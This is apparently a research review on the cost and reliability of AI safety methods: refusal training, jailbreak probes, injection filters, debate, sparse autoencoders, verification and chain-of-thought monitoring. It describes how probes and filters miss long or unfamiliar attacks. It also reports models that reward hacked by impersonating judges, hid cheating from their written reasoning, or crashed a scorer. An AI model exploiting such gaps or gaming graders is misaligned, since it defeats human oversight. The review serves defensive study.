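The derivation starts from how a model chooses a word. It turns the prompt into a list of numbers, *h*, and it stores another list, *W*, for each word in its vocabulary. A word's score is *W* · *h*, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. The word's probability is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials for all words. In the gap between two words' log-probabilities, that sum cancels:

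log *p*(A) − log *p*(B) = (*W*A − *W*B) · *h*

Training widens this gap by moving *h* in the direction *W*A − *W*B. If the move has size η, the score of any word *z* changes by

η *W*z · (*W*A − *W*B)

For simplicity, suppose each list holds one number: 3 for "Never", 2 for "No" and −2 for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves *h* in the direction 2 − 3 = −1. With η = 1, the score of "Never" changes by −3, that of "No" by −2 and that of "Yes" by +2. "No" has gained on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained on both. This happens because "No" and "Never" have so much in common that moving *h* away from "Never" also moves it away from "No".

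The full analysis also covers changes to the stored lists and answers of many words. For longer answers, Razin and colleagues add up the model's internal lists at each step of an answer to get a total, *S*, and define a similarity score:

CHES = *S*A · *S*B − *S*A · *S*A

A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly, and training on the pair is more likely to lower the probability of the preferred answer. The analysis simplifies by assuming that training can adjust the internal lists directly. Still, the score identified the most damaging pairs in real datasets, while other similarity measures did not.

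A developer may train a model on pairs in which both answers are refusals and one is merely better worded. Pushing the model away from the worse refusal can push it away from refusing. Razin and colleagues used DPO-style training to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. The researchers found the problem by counting refusals. The training loss would not have revealed it, because the loss can improve steadily while the preferred answers become less likely.

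Removing the pairs with high similarity scores prevented the drop in refusals in the experiments. It worked better than a common alternative, which adds a term to the training loss that directly rewards the preferred answer. Filtering keeps most of DPO's saving, because scoring a pair needs only the model's internal lists of numbers for the two answers. But the experiments only covered models with up to 8 billion parameters. A developer that skips the filter may also end up with a model that is less safe than the one it started with.

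### Probes that overlooked attacks in long prompts

Google DeepMind trained its probes for Gemini on short prompts because training on long ones was much more expensive. Kramár and colleagues then tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, made by adding a request to a large amount of computer code. Two older designs that averaged over the whole prompt caught most short attacks but missed 88 and 99 percent of the long ones.

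| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Linear probe, running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe, highest token | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 21.9% |
| Probe DeepMind selected | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
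| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily, which should help it find a short attack in a long text. It gives each token a weight of exp(*s*), where *s* is a learned relevance score, and takes a weighted average. Suppose an attack contains ten tokens that score 8 and every other token scores 0. The ten tokens have a combined weight of about 29,800, which is 97 percent of the total in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but 3 percent in a prompt of 900,000. A probe trained only on short prompts would not have needed to learn larger scores.

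Taking the highest score in the prompt instead of an average removes this dilution, but it gives longer prompts more chances to set off a false alarm. If each harmless passage has a one-in-a-million chance of looking dangerous, and the passages are independent, a prompt with 1,000 passages sets off a false alarm 0.1 percent of the time and one with 900,000 does so 59 percent of the time. This tradeoff is why the probe that used the single highest-scoring token caught every long attack but also flagged 44 percent of harmless long prompts. The design that DeepMind selected averages scores over ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average, so one odd token rarely sets off an alarm.

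The new design solved the problem of length but did not make the probe reliable on every kind of attack. It missed 26 percent of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, compared with 14 percent for Flash, and 42 percent of attacks from an automated red-teaming system, compared with 21 percent for Flash. It did better than Flash on known jailbreaks, missing 2.4 percent compared with 8.7 percent. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence, and they recommend training on more varied data as well as choosing a better design.

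The overall error in the table would have hidden the original failure because it gives so much weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. By that measure, the attention probe scored better than Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a language model with an error of 3.7 percent, even though the probe missed seven out of eight long attacks.

### Text filters that failed on new sources

Some filters cost far less than a language model because they only count words and short strings of letters. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, tested several on 43,523 prompts from nine public collections, 55 percent of them malicious. They reported F1, a score that combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that really are malicious) with recall (the share of malicious prompts that the filter flags):

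F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 for a perfect filter and low if either precision or recall is low. On a random sample from all nine collections, the cheapest filter scored 0.964, almost matching a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma model that cost 80 times as much to run. The researchers then trained the filters on four collections and tested them on the other five.

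| Classifier | Cost per million requests | F1, familiar sources | F1, new sources | Attacks caught, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-count filter (SVM) | $0.17 | 0.964 | 0.424 | 27% |
| Decision trees (LightGBM) | $2.77 | 0.968 | 0.412 | 26% |
| Fine-tuned Gemma, 2 billion parameters | $13.54 | 0.974 | 0.795 | 67% |
| Mamba, 130 million parameters | $6.80 | 0.960 | 0.981 | 98% |

All of the word-counting filters had F1 scores below 0.43. The cheapest had a precision of 0.992 and a recall of 0.270, which gives an F1 of 0.424. It was nearly always right when it flagged a prompt, but it missed almost three-quarters of the attacks. Words missing from the training data carry almost no weight in such a filter, so it classifies a new kind of attack as harmless.

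F1 is a poor guide on this second test because 97 percent of the prompts were malicious. A filter that flagged everything would have scored 0.985, higher than any filter in the table. The test included only 100 harmless prompts. Mamba's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 40 of them, while the cheapest filter flagged about seven. So part of Mamba's apparent advantage comes from flagging far more harmless prompts. Mamba may also have had an easier test, because every experiment, including the one with training data from all nine collections, used the same trained version of it.

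A cascade, in which a first filter passes uncertain cases to a better model, caught few of the attacks that the filter missed, because the filter was confident in most of its errors. Majhi and colleagues put decision trees in front of Mamba and sent it the prompts on which the trees were unsure, about 20 percent of the new-source test. The trees had missed 2,307 of the 3,196 attacks, and Mamba caught 397 of those. The other 1,910, or 60 percent of all the attacks, still got through. Majhi and colleagues report that the trees confidently passed 72 percent of the attacks, but the true share was at most 60 percent, because the trees must have been unsure about the 397 that Mamba caught.

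Tripling the range of scores that counts as unsure raised the cascade's F1 on new sources from 0.478 to 0.573 and hardly changed the result on familiar ones. The researchers suggest calling the larger model more often when unfamiliar traffic is common, but this gives up part of the saving, so the problem is only partly fixed. On disguised versions of familiar attacks, though, the cheap decision-tree filter scored 0.948 and the fine-tuned Gemma only 0.687.

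### Short benchmarks and stronger models

Shortened evaluations can fail in a similar way. Methods such as the 100-question version of MMLU rely on the results of earlier models, and Zhang, Dorner and Hardt reported in 2025 that small subsets of questions give inaccurate results for models that are better than the ones used to fit the subsets.

This can happen if every earlier model failed the hardest tenth of a benchmark. Their results don't show which of those questions a better model could answer, so a method fitted to those results will predict that the next model fails them all too. If the new model answers half of them correctly, its true score is 5 percentage points higher than the estimate. On a test of dangerous knowledge, the shortened version would then understate the ability the developer most wants to detect in the models that have the most of it.

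Running the full benchmark on the stronger model and comparing the two scores reveals the error. A random selection of questions avoids this bias whatever the model's ability, but it is less precise. With 100 random questions and a true score of 80 percent, the result falls within 8 points of the true score in 95 percent of cases. A developer can also use the cheap subset for routine checks during training and run the full test whenever a model scores higher than all earlier ones. This keeps most of the saving, because only a few versions of a model will be the strongest so far.

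### Classifiers that became cheaper and stronger

The jailbreak classifiers that Anthropic described in 2026 are the main counterexample. The final system used a small fraction of the compute that the older pair of classifiers needed, and it refused slightly fewer ordinary requests. Attackers also found fewer serious vulnerabilities per attempt. The numbers are small, but nothing suggests that reducing compute weakened protection.

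Reusing the main model's activations cannot be the whole reason, because some of the probes DeepMind tested did that too and still missed long attacks. Anthropic's researchers also worked in a different order: they first made the old design more robust, which took more compute, and only then reduced the compute it needed. They compared the language-model classifiers at similar refusal rates and had people attack each new version.

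Those attacks mattered because the 2025 tests of probes had used only attacks written against other classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues thought a probe might be especially vulnerable to direct attack because it is built into the model the attacker is trying to manipulate. Until people had attacked the probes themselves, the 2025 results justified more research but not replacing the expensive classifiers.

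### A checklist for cheaper safety methods

These cases suggest four checks to make before a cheap version replaces an expensive one.

1. Compare the two at the same false-refusal rate. The running-average probe missed fewer long attacks than the one DeepMind selected, 1.7 percent against 3.0, but it flagged eleven times as many harmless long prompts. The comparison also needs enough harmless requests: a classifier that flags none of 100 could still have a false-refusal rate of about 3 percent, and ruling out a rate of 0.1 percent takes about 3,000.

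2. Test both on unfamiliar data. A random split of one dataset puts close relatives of the test prompts into the training set, so developers should hold back whole sources, and should include longer texts and conversations with several turns. Familiar data can also make a cheap method look worse than it is. Cunningham and colleagues found that classifiers with only a few retrained layers had clearly higher errors on data like their training set than fully trained classifiers that did equally well on new attacks.

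3. Have people attack the cheap version itself, with a stronger test than the one used to train it. Old attacks reveal only the weaknesses that the two versions share. In a cascade, the first stage needs its own test. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even a small loss of quality there, measured on ordinary data, could give an attacker a significant advantage.

4. Look for rare failures, and report each kind separately. Suppose 1 percent of attacks arrive in very long prompts, and a new probe misses all of those but only 5 percent of the rest. Its overall miss rate is 5.95 percent, which looks like a small price for a large saving, although anyone who learns of the gap can use it every time. An average over past traffic assumes that attackers will keep behaving as they did before the developer changed the defence.

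## Which safety methods are still too expensive?

Cost is still an obstacle for at least four safety methods: debate between AI systems, interpretability with sparse autoencoders, mathematical proofs about neural networks, and keeping a model's written reasoning readable. Jailbreak classifiers, benchmarks and training on human feedback all became much cheaper, but companies use these methods every day and often write about them, so judging research only by them would make it look more successful than it has been.

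### What debate could save in theory

RLHF works when a person can tell which of two answers is better. A long contract is harder to judge because one misplaced comma can cost millions, so an expert would have to read the whole document to produce a single training label. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a method called debate in 2018, in which one AI system defends an answer and another attacks it. The judge, a person or a weaker model, has to settle only the point they disagree on.

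The original theory of debate assumed that the honest debater had unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) removed that assumption in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. In their simplest protocol, one debater writes out every step of the work, the other names a step it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. They proved that for a task of *T* steps, the honest debater needs at most about *T* × log *T* steps, times a constant, to win against an opponent with unlimited computing power. For a million steps, log *T* is about 20. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the task is. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

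A constant number can still be large. Suppose a model is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and it estimates that three-quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in one of them. If the other debater objects, the judge has to poll raters to check the estimate. The required precision depends on *K*, which limits how much small errors in such estimates can change the final answer. The published protocol collects

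192 × (150*K*)² × log 100

ratings for the disputed step, or about 20 million when *K* is 1. At a dollar each, one training label would cost $20 million. The formula is there to make the proof work, and a practical version could presumably use far fewer ratings. But the number grows with the square of *K*, so debate saves little on arguments in which small errors build up.

A later result measures the judge's reading instead. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, represent a task as a circuit of simple logical operations and prove that the judge never needs to read more than

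log₂(number of operations) + 3

bits. For about a million operations, that is 23 bits: 20 to learn which operation the second debater disputes, and three to check its output against its two inputs.

These savings depend on someone finding the error. A dishonest debater can prevent this with what researchers call an obfuscated argument, which splits an easy question into hard ones. Suppose the debater claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. It splits all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. The opponent can run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, but finding the range with a factor would take far too much computing.

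*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) has the opponent estimate how likely each claim is to be true, instead of finding the false one. The first debater then has to pick an estimate and show that it is too high or too low. If exactly one of ten claims is false and neither side knows which, the opponent can give each a 90 percent chance of being true. The first debater will probably pick a true claim, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, and after another such round by 1 point. The reward depends on the size of the error, so the first debater gains very little from obfuscation.

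The protocol rejects correct arguments if small changes in the probabilities of their parts could overturn the conclusion. The bound on the opponent's computing contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in each round. That factor is 64 for two claims, 32,768 for five and about a billion for ten. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the first version of the main theorem by redefining how stable an argument must be.

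Debate also assumes two equally capable models, one of them truthful. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) showed that a single model can sometimes prove its answer to the judge without an opponent. This works, for example, if the answer would stay the same even when a small share of the human judgements were wrong, because the judge can then check a sample of them. It cannot work for every task, since some answers depend on every judgement being right.

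### What happened when models debated

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured both the benefit and the cost of debate. A strong model answered programming or logic problems, a second copy criticised the answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. The table gives the cost per problem, excluding the original answer. The last column shows the gain in macro-F1 (the average of the judge's F1 scores on right and wrong answers) from one critique.

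| Debaters and judge | Judge alone | One critique | Full debate | Gain from one critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | $0.06 | $0.13 | $0.49 | 0.177 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | $0.43 | $0.76 | $1.55 | 0.140 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | $0.016 | $0.021 | $0.059 | 0.185 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | $0.009 | $0.012 | $0.033 | 0.023 (could be chance) |
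| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | $0.001 | $0.002 | $0.003 | −0.016 (could be chance) |

In the three pairings where debate helped, a single critique worked as well as a full debate and cost between a quarter and half as much. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge often failed to check what the critic wrote. In one case, a critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge approved the program with 99 percent confidence, citing a line of code for handling zero that wasn't in the program.

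A stronger judge also reduced the need for a critic. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122-billion-parameter model, the score without a critique rose from 0.661 to 0.801, while the score with one critique stayed at about 0.85. A developer can buy a better judge today, but debate is meant for a time when the model that needs supervision is the strongest available.

Training with debate is more expensive than using it to check finished answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 60 percent of the way through training, almost every solution contained comments impersonating the judge or the critic, and accuracy was falling while the reward rose.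 With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent instead of 72.6 and then held steady. Training against the true answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap. The steadiness matters more than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy starts to fall and training should stop.

The debate runs took more steps to reach their peak. Half of each batch trained the critic instead of the solver, and the researchers cut the learning rate fourfold to keep training stable. They also limited the critic to 150 words, because in early runs it won nearly every debate by writing long critiques that swayed the judge. The limit stopped this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

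People seem to benefit from debate more reliably than weak models do, which makes human judges harder to replace. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, still not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Weighted group votes reached 65.3 percent, but a developer would have to pay several people per question. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could be due to chance.

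In all three experiments, the researchers used questions with known answers so that they could score the results. They did not test whether debate works on open-ended research or matters of judgement, where developers need it most.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers who want to know what a model is computing can look at its activations, but a single number in them often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these. As *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes it, the autoencoder turns a list of activations *x* into a much longer list

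*c* = ReLU(*Mx* + *b*)

where *M* and *b* are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A second step rebuilds *x* from *c*. Training favours accurate rebuilding with as few non-zero entries in *c* as possible, in the hope that each entry will stand for one recognisable thing, such as legal language or an error in code.

These autoencoders are expensive because they are large and many are needed. Suppose a layer produces 4,000 activations and the longer list has 100,000 entries. *M* then holds 400 million numbers, and the step that rebuilds *x* uses another 400 million. A model with 40 layers, studied at three places in each, would need 120 autoencoders with 96 billion parameters in total. Researchers must also run the main model on a lot of text to produce the activations.

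*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) provides such a set for every layer of Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and for some layers of the 27-billion model. Training it took roughly a fifth of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3, or about eleven times that used to fine-tune InstructGPT. Google released the set because the cost kept most researchers outside industry from training their own. The release spared others that expense but did not make the method cheaper. The autoencoders fit only the models they were trained on, so Google had to train a new set, Gemma Scope 2, for Gemma 3.

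*Group-SAE* (2024) lowers the cost by training one autoencoder for each group of layers, so 40 layers in groups of five would need eight autoencoders instead of 40. But researchers disagree about how to measure an autoencoder's quality, so it is hard to tell how much quality a cheaper design loses. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that common automatic scores do not separate a trained model from one with random parameters. A random model has learned nothing, so a good score is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found what a trained model learned.

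This is a serious problem for a safety check, because when an autoencoder finds no sign of deception, the model may be honest or the autoencoder may have missed the relevant pattern. A probe avoids some of this uncertainty because it learns from labelled examples, and its developer can count the attacks it misses. But a probe can find only what someone thought to label, while researchers hope autoencoders will reveal dangers nobody had listed.

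### Proofs about neural networks

Testing a safeguard with attacks can show that it fails, but not that it will withstand every possible attack. Formal verification can prove that it will, within stated limits. For an image classifier, a proof might establish that changing the colour values in a particular photograph by up to 8 steps each will never alter its label.

Many networks are built from neurons that pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Once a verifier has determined which of the two each neuron does, the rest is ordinary linear algebra. If it can't determine this for *k* neurons, it may have to examine as many as 2*ᵏ* combinations, which is about a million for 20 neurons and a thousand trillion for 50.

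Verifiers avoid most of these combinations by calculating the range of values that each neuron can take. If a neuron's input always lies between 2 and 5, the verifier can skip the case where the input is negative. Ranges are quick to calculate but can be too wide. Suppose two neurons always output the same number, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the next neuron subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only the ranges calculates a range of −1 to 1. It may then fail to prove something true and have to split the problem into smaller cases. Much of the research is on tighter ranges and better ways to split.

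An annual competition tracks the results of tools that verify neural networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams ran their tools on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, using hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) again compared tools on speed and on how well they scale. In 2022, the organisers included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters and one of the larger networks in the competition's history. Some of the VGG-16 tests allowed only a single pixel to change.

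GPT-3 has more than 1,200 times as many parameters as VGG-16, and a language model runs again for every token it writes. Even a verifier fast enough to handle that would need a precise statement to prove. "The label stays the same" is easy to write as mathematics, but nobody knows how to write "the answer does not help anyone build a weapon" that way. A developer could try to prove something narrower, such as that swapping words for listed synonyms never changes a safety classifier's output, but an attacker could still get around that proof by writing a different prompt.

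### Keeping written reasoning readable

An automated monitor can check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. This is fairly cheap because the model has already written the reasoning. Keeping the reasoning informative requires a larger sacrifice from the developer, which OpenAI has called a "monitorability tax."

OpenAI has used the term for two different sacrifices. In *CoT Monitoring*, from March 2025, it means giving up a way to improve a model's behaviour. Rewarding a model for reasoning that passes the monitor improves its behaviour at first, but with too much of this training the model learns to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning. The developer may therefore have to avoid training on the reasoning.

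*Monitoring Monitorability*, from December 2025, applies the term to running costs. Models that reason at greater length are generally easier to monitor, so a developer could replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The two can be equally capable, but the smaller one uses more computing in total. The tax is

(cost per token, small ÷ large) × (tokens written, small ÷ large) − 1

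Suppose the smaller model costs a fifth as much per token but needs eight times as many tokens. The tax is then 8/5 − 1, or 60 percent. Users also wait longer, and the monitor has to process eight times as much text.

Recent work may reduce this tax. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training that largely restored readable reasoning in models that had lost it, for example because their reasoning had been compressed. It also made models without this problem easier to monitor. If the training works on the largest models, a developer might get informative reasoning without switching to a smaller one.

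A model's reasoning can become unreadable for many reasons, though, and a fix for one may not help with another. The known causes already included pressure from monitors and the accidental exposure of reasoning to graders, and *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds badly specified rewards. Future models may also reason in internal numbers instead of words. If that turns out to be cheaper, developers that keep to words will have higher costs than those that don't.

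Measuring the problem is difficult too. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) tests whether a person could follow a model's reasoning, but not whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish an indicator for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on. One condition is that reading the reasoning catches more than watching only the model's actions.

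### What separates these from the methods that became cheap?

The cheaper methods tend to reuse computation that has already been done and have a clear measure of success. Companies also tend to use them daily, and their target changes little.

| Method | Reuses existing computation? | Clear measure of success? | In daily use? | Fixed target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | Yes, the pretrained model | Mostly: which answer people prefer | Yes | Mostly |
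| Jailbreak classifiers | Yes, the main model's activations | Yes: attacks missed and harmless requests refused | Yes | Partly: the forbidden subjects are listed, but attackers adapt |
| Shortened benchmarks | Yes, earlier models' results | Yes: the score on the full test | Yes, during training | Yes, until models outgrow the test |
| Debate | No, it needs new arguments | Only where the answer is known | Not yet | No: the judge must keep up with stronger models |
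| Sparse autoencoders | Partly: they read activations but need long training | No | Mainly in research | No: each model needs a new set |
| Formal verification | No | Yes: the proof succeeds or fails | Rarely | Yes for image classifiers; nobody has defined one for chatbots |
| Readable reasoning | Yes, text the model has already written | Partly | Yes | No: new training methods can undo it |

No single property is enough. Formal verification has the clearest measure of success in the table and a yearly competition, but the number of cases to check can still double with each uncertain neuron. Readable reasoning benefits from both reuse and daily use, but its main drawback is the advantage developers give up to keep it, and faster software can't remove that drawback.

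It is also hard to tell whether daily use drives costs down. A company that runs a classifier on every request has a strong reason to make it cheaper, because it would save money every day. But companies also tend to adopt methods that are already close to affordable. The table covers only seven methods, chosen after their costs were known, so it is useful for deciding what to look for but not for separating cause from effect.

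A single critique is the version of debate closest to being cheap. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, it cost from a fraction of a cent to 76 cents per problem. Programming is an everyday use of AI with answers that software can check, but a developer can often run the code's tests instead of using a debate.

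## How much of the saving is due to safety research?

Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers became about 40 times cheaper to run between two versions, but part of that saving would have happened even if nobody had worked on them. General-purpose models keep improving, and a developer can build its classifier from a better one. Chips and the software that runs models also get cheaper. Product demand lowers costs indirectly, by giving a company a reason to pay people to look for savings. To judge what research on the safety method contributed, we have to estimate what the method would cost today without that research.

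### Splitting up the classifier saving

Cunningham and colleagues published enough figures for a rough estimate. The table starts from their exchange classifier, the version that used the most compute of those they compared, and sets the older pair of classifiers at 100.

| Step | Compute afterwards | Reduction | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange classifier | 150 | | |
| Newer classifier model and faster software | 50 | 3-fold | General model progress and engineering |
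| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 1.8-fold | Research on the method |
| Probe in place of the small classifier | 3.5 | 7.9-fold | Research on the method |

The three reductions multiply to about 43-fold, and the cascade and the probe together contribute a factor of about 14. With only the newer model and faster software, the exchange classifier would have added about 12 percent to the main model's compute, down from 36 percent but still above Leike's threshold of 10 percent. With only the cascade and the probe, it would have added about 2.5 percent. So research on the method made the larger difference and was probably enough on its own to make the classifiers affordable. Cheaper chips hardly affect these percentages, because they also lower the cost of running the main model.

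The split is less exact than the table suggests, partly because it depends on the order of the changes. If we count units of compute saved instead of multiplying factors, the newer model and software account for 100 of the 146.5 units, or 68 percent, because they came first. If Anthropic had started with the probe, which passes on only 5.5 percent of exchanges, compute would have fallen from 150 units to about 8, and the newer model and software would have accounted for only 3 percent of the total saving. Factors vary less with the order, but they still depend on it. A probe placed in front of the original exchange classifier would have reduced compute 18-fold instead of 7.9-fold, and the cascade of two language models would have been credited with no reduction, because the probe replaced its first stage. The factors of 3 for the newer model and software and 1.8 for the cascade are also approximate,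 since a calculation from the share of traffic that reached each classifier gives about 2.3 for each.

The labels in the last column are debatable too. The 3-fold reduction includes improvements to the classifiers' own software, and 14 of the paper's 29 authors worked on infrastructure, so some of what looks like general progress was safety engineering. But a probe works only because capability research produced a main model that already represents the meaning of a text well. The basic ideas also came from outside safety research. Kramár and colleagues trace cascades to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, and linear probes to a 2016 technique for studying what neural networks represent. Safety researchers had to adapt these methods to handle answers that arrive one token at a time and attackers who look for gaps.

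Another way to estimate the contribution is to calculate how long a company would have waited for the same saving without the research. The two versions of Claude Haiku behind the classifiers came out about a year apart. If newer models and software cut the cost 3-fold every year, a 43-fold reduction would take 3.4 years. At the 13-fold annual reduction that Epoch AI estimates for the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score, it would take about a year and a half. Both calculations assume that the main model costs the same to run and that attackers don't improve. Since the work took about a year, research on the method brought the saving forward by about six months to two and a half years.

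### Where product demand came in

The effect of demand is easiest to see in the timing of the work. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cybersecurity safeguards. After users objected to the hidden restrictions on AI research, a spokesperson told Fortune that the company was working to reduce false positives "as fast as possible". The biology classifier improved within nine weeks of launch, while paying customers were encountering it every day.

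But customers wanted the model, not the classifier, and Anthropic could have met their demand sooner by launching with weaker safeguards. Because it chose not to, it needed better classifiers to meet that demand, so the commercial motive and the safety policy can't be cleanly separated.

### General models and cheaper feedback

In training on human feedback, general progress in AI probably accounts for more of the saving than safety research does. The strongest example of a contribution from safety research is the reward model, which Christiano and colleagues developed to reduce human labour. Later savings came more from other fields. PPO was a general reinforcement learning algorithm, tested on games and simulated robots before OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, and DeepSeek devised GRPO for mathematics. Bai and colleagues contributed the idea of judging answers by written principles,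 but the method needed a model that could apply them. The later fall in the price of an AI label, from about 6 cents to less than 1 cent, came mostly from cheaper models.

A system for updating a safety classifier shows the same dependence. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the security company Sangfor keeps its classifier up to date. When Sangfor's staff confirm a new kind of attack, they give the system a description and at least 30 examples. GPT-5 and two Chinese models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples. Other software checks these, selects those that are difficult for the current classifier along with some easy ones, and retrains the classifier on them.

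An update now takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. Sangfor's staff previously needed 40 to 90 hours to label data, train the classifier, inspect its mistakes and repeat the process. Over two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats.

The researchers' rule for selecting examples cut the new training data by about a third to a half without lowering performance. On gambling requests, training on 2,740 selected examples gave an F1 score of 98.6, against 97.3 for all 4,000 and 90.1 for the difficult ones alone. On role-play jailbreaks, 2,235 selected examples did as well as the full set. But most of the saving in human labour came from using general models to write and label the examples. The one threat the system failed to handle was an attack in a language with little available text, and Ming and colleagues attribute the failure to the general models' weakness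 in such languages.

### What the savings cost to find

The two main papers on Anthropic's classifiers appeared in January 2025 and January 2026. Cunningham and colleagues do not report how much staff time the second paper took, but if its 29 authors averaged three months each, the total would be about seven person-years.

Testing added much more to the cost. People made almost 1.7 million attempts to break the four systems in the comparison. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, which would be worth about $260,000 at $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid safety researchers in a later study. Anthropic offered top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign. The British and American governments' AI testing bodies and the nonprofit FAR.AI also attacked various versions, so outsiders bore some of the cost.

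Much of the effort went into problems that a description of the finished method would leave out. Software bugs sometimes let attackers through even when the classifier was sound, so the team had to test the whole system. Saving the main model's activations for probe training was slower than recalculating them. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving them, probably because their probes read one layer instead of all of them. Another developer can now choose between the two approaches without repeating the experiments.

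Some of the work must be repeated for every new model. A probe reads the internal activations of one version of a model, and *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that earlier research had not systematically tested whether an old probe stays reliable after a routine update. Retraining a probe takes little computing, but paying people to attack the new one costs far more than retraining it.

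### Can AI do the research?

If AI systems can find these savings themselves, the research could become cheaper too. In an early test, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to search for probe designs. They started from a simple attention probe and trained each of the roughly 2,500 designs only on short prompts to keep costs down.

AlphaEvolve closed half the gap to a perfect probe on the measure used in the search, but only a little over a quarter on the paper's final measure, where the error fell from 3.53 to 2.53 percent. The researchers' own probe had an error of 2.64 percent. When they resampled the results to see how much depended on luck, each probe had the lower error about half the time. AlphaEvolve also independently found one of their main ideas, which was to take the highest score in a prompt instead of an average.

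The comparison slightly favours AlphaEvolve because it received feedback on some long prompts during the search, though it also worked with an earlier mixture of training data. More computing could not have replaced searching for a better design. Training the same design 100 times and keeping the one that did best in validation typically reduced the error by 0.3 percentage points, while moving from the simplest design to the best one reduced it by 3.9 points.

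People still had to do a lot of preparation. They ran small searches first, looked for gains that disappeared on other tests, fixed the scoring and tried again. Some early progress came from lucky random starting points. In a related project to improve automated attacks, AlphaEvolve learned to write prompts so long that they crashed the server, because the scoring counted a missing response as a success. After the researchers fixed this, AlphaEvolve raised the attacks' success rate from 20 to 26 percent.

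Later systems ran their own experiments with less direction. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an attempt to train a strong model using a weaker model's judgements. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weaker one, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 after a further five days and cost about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics and, less well, on programming, but it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system.

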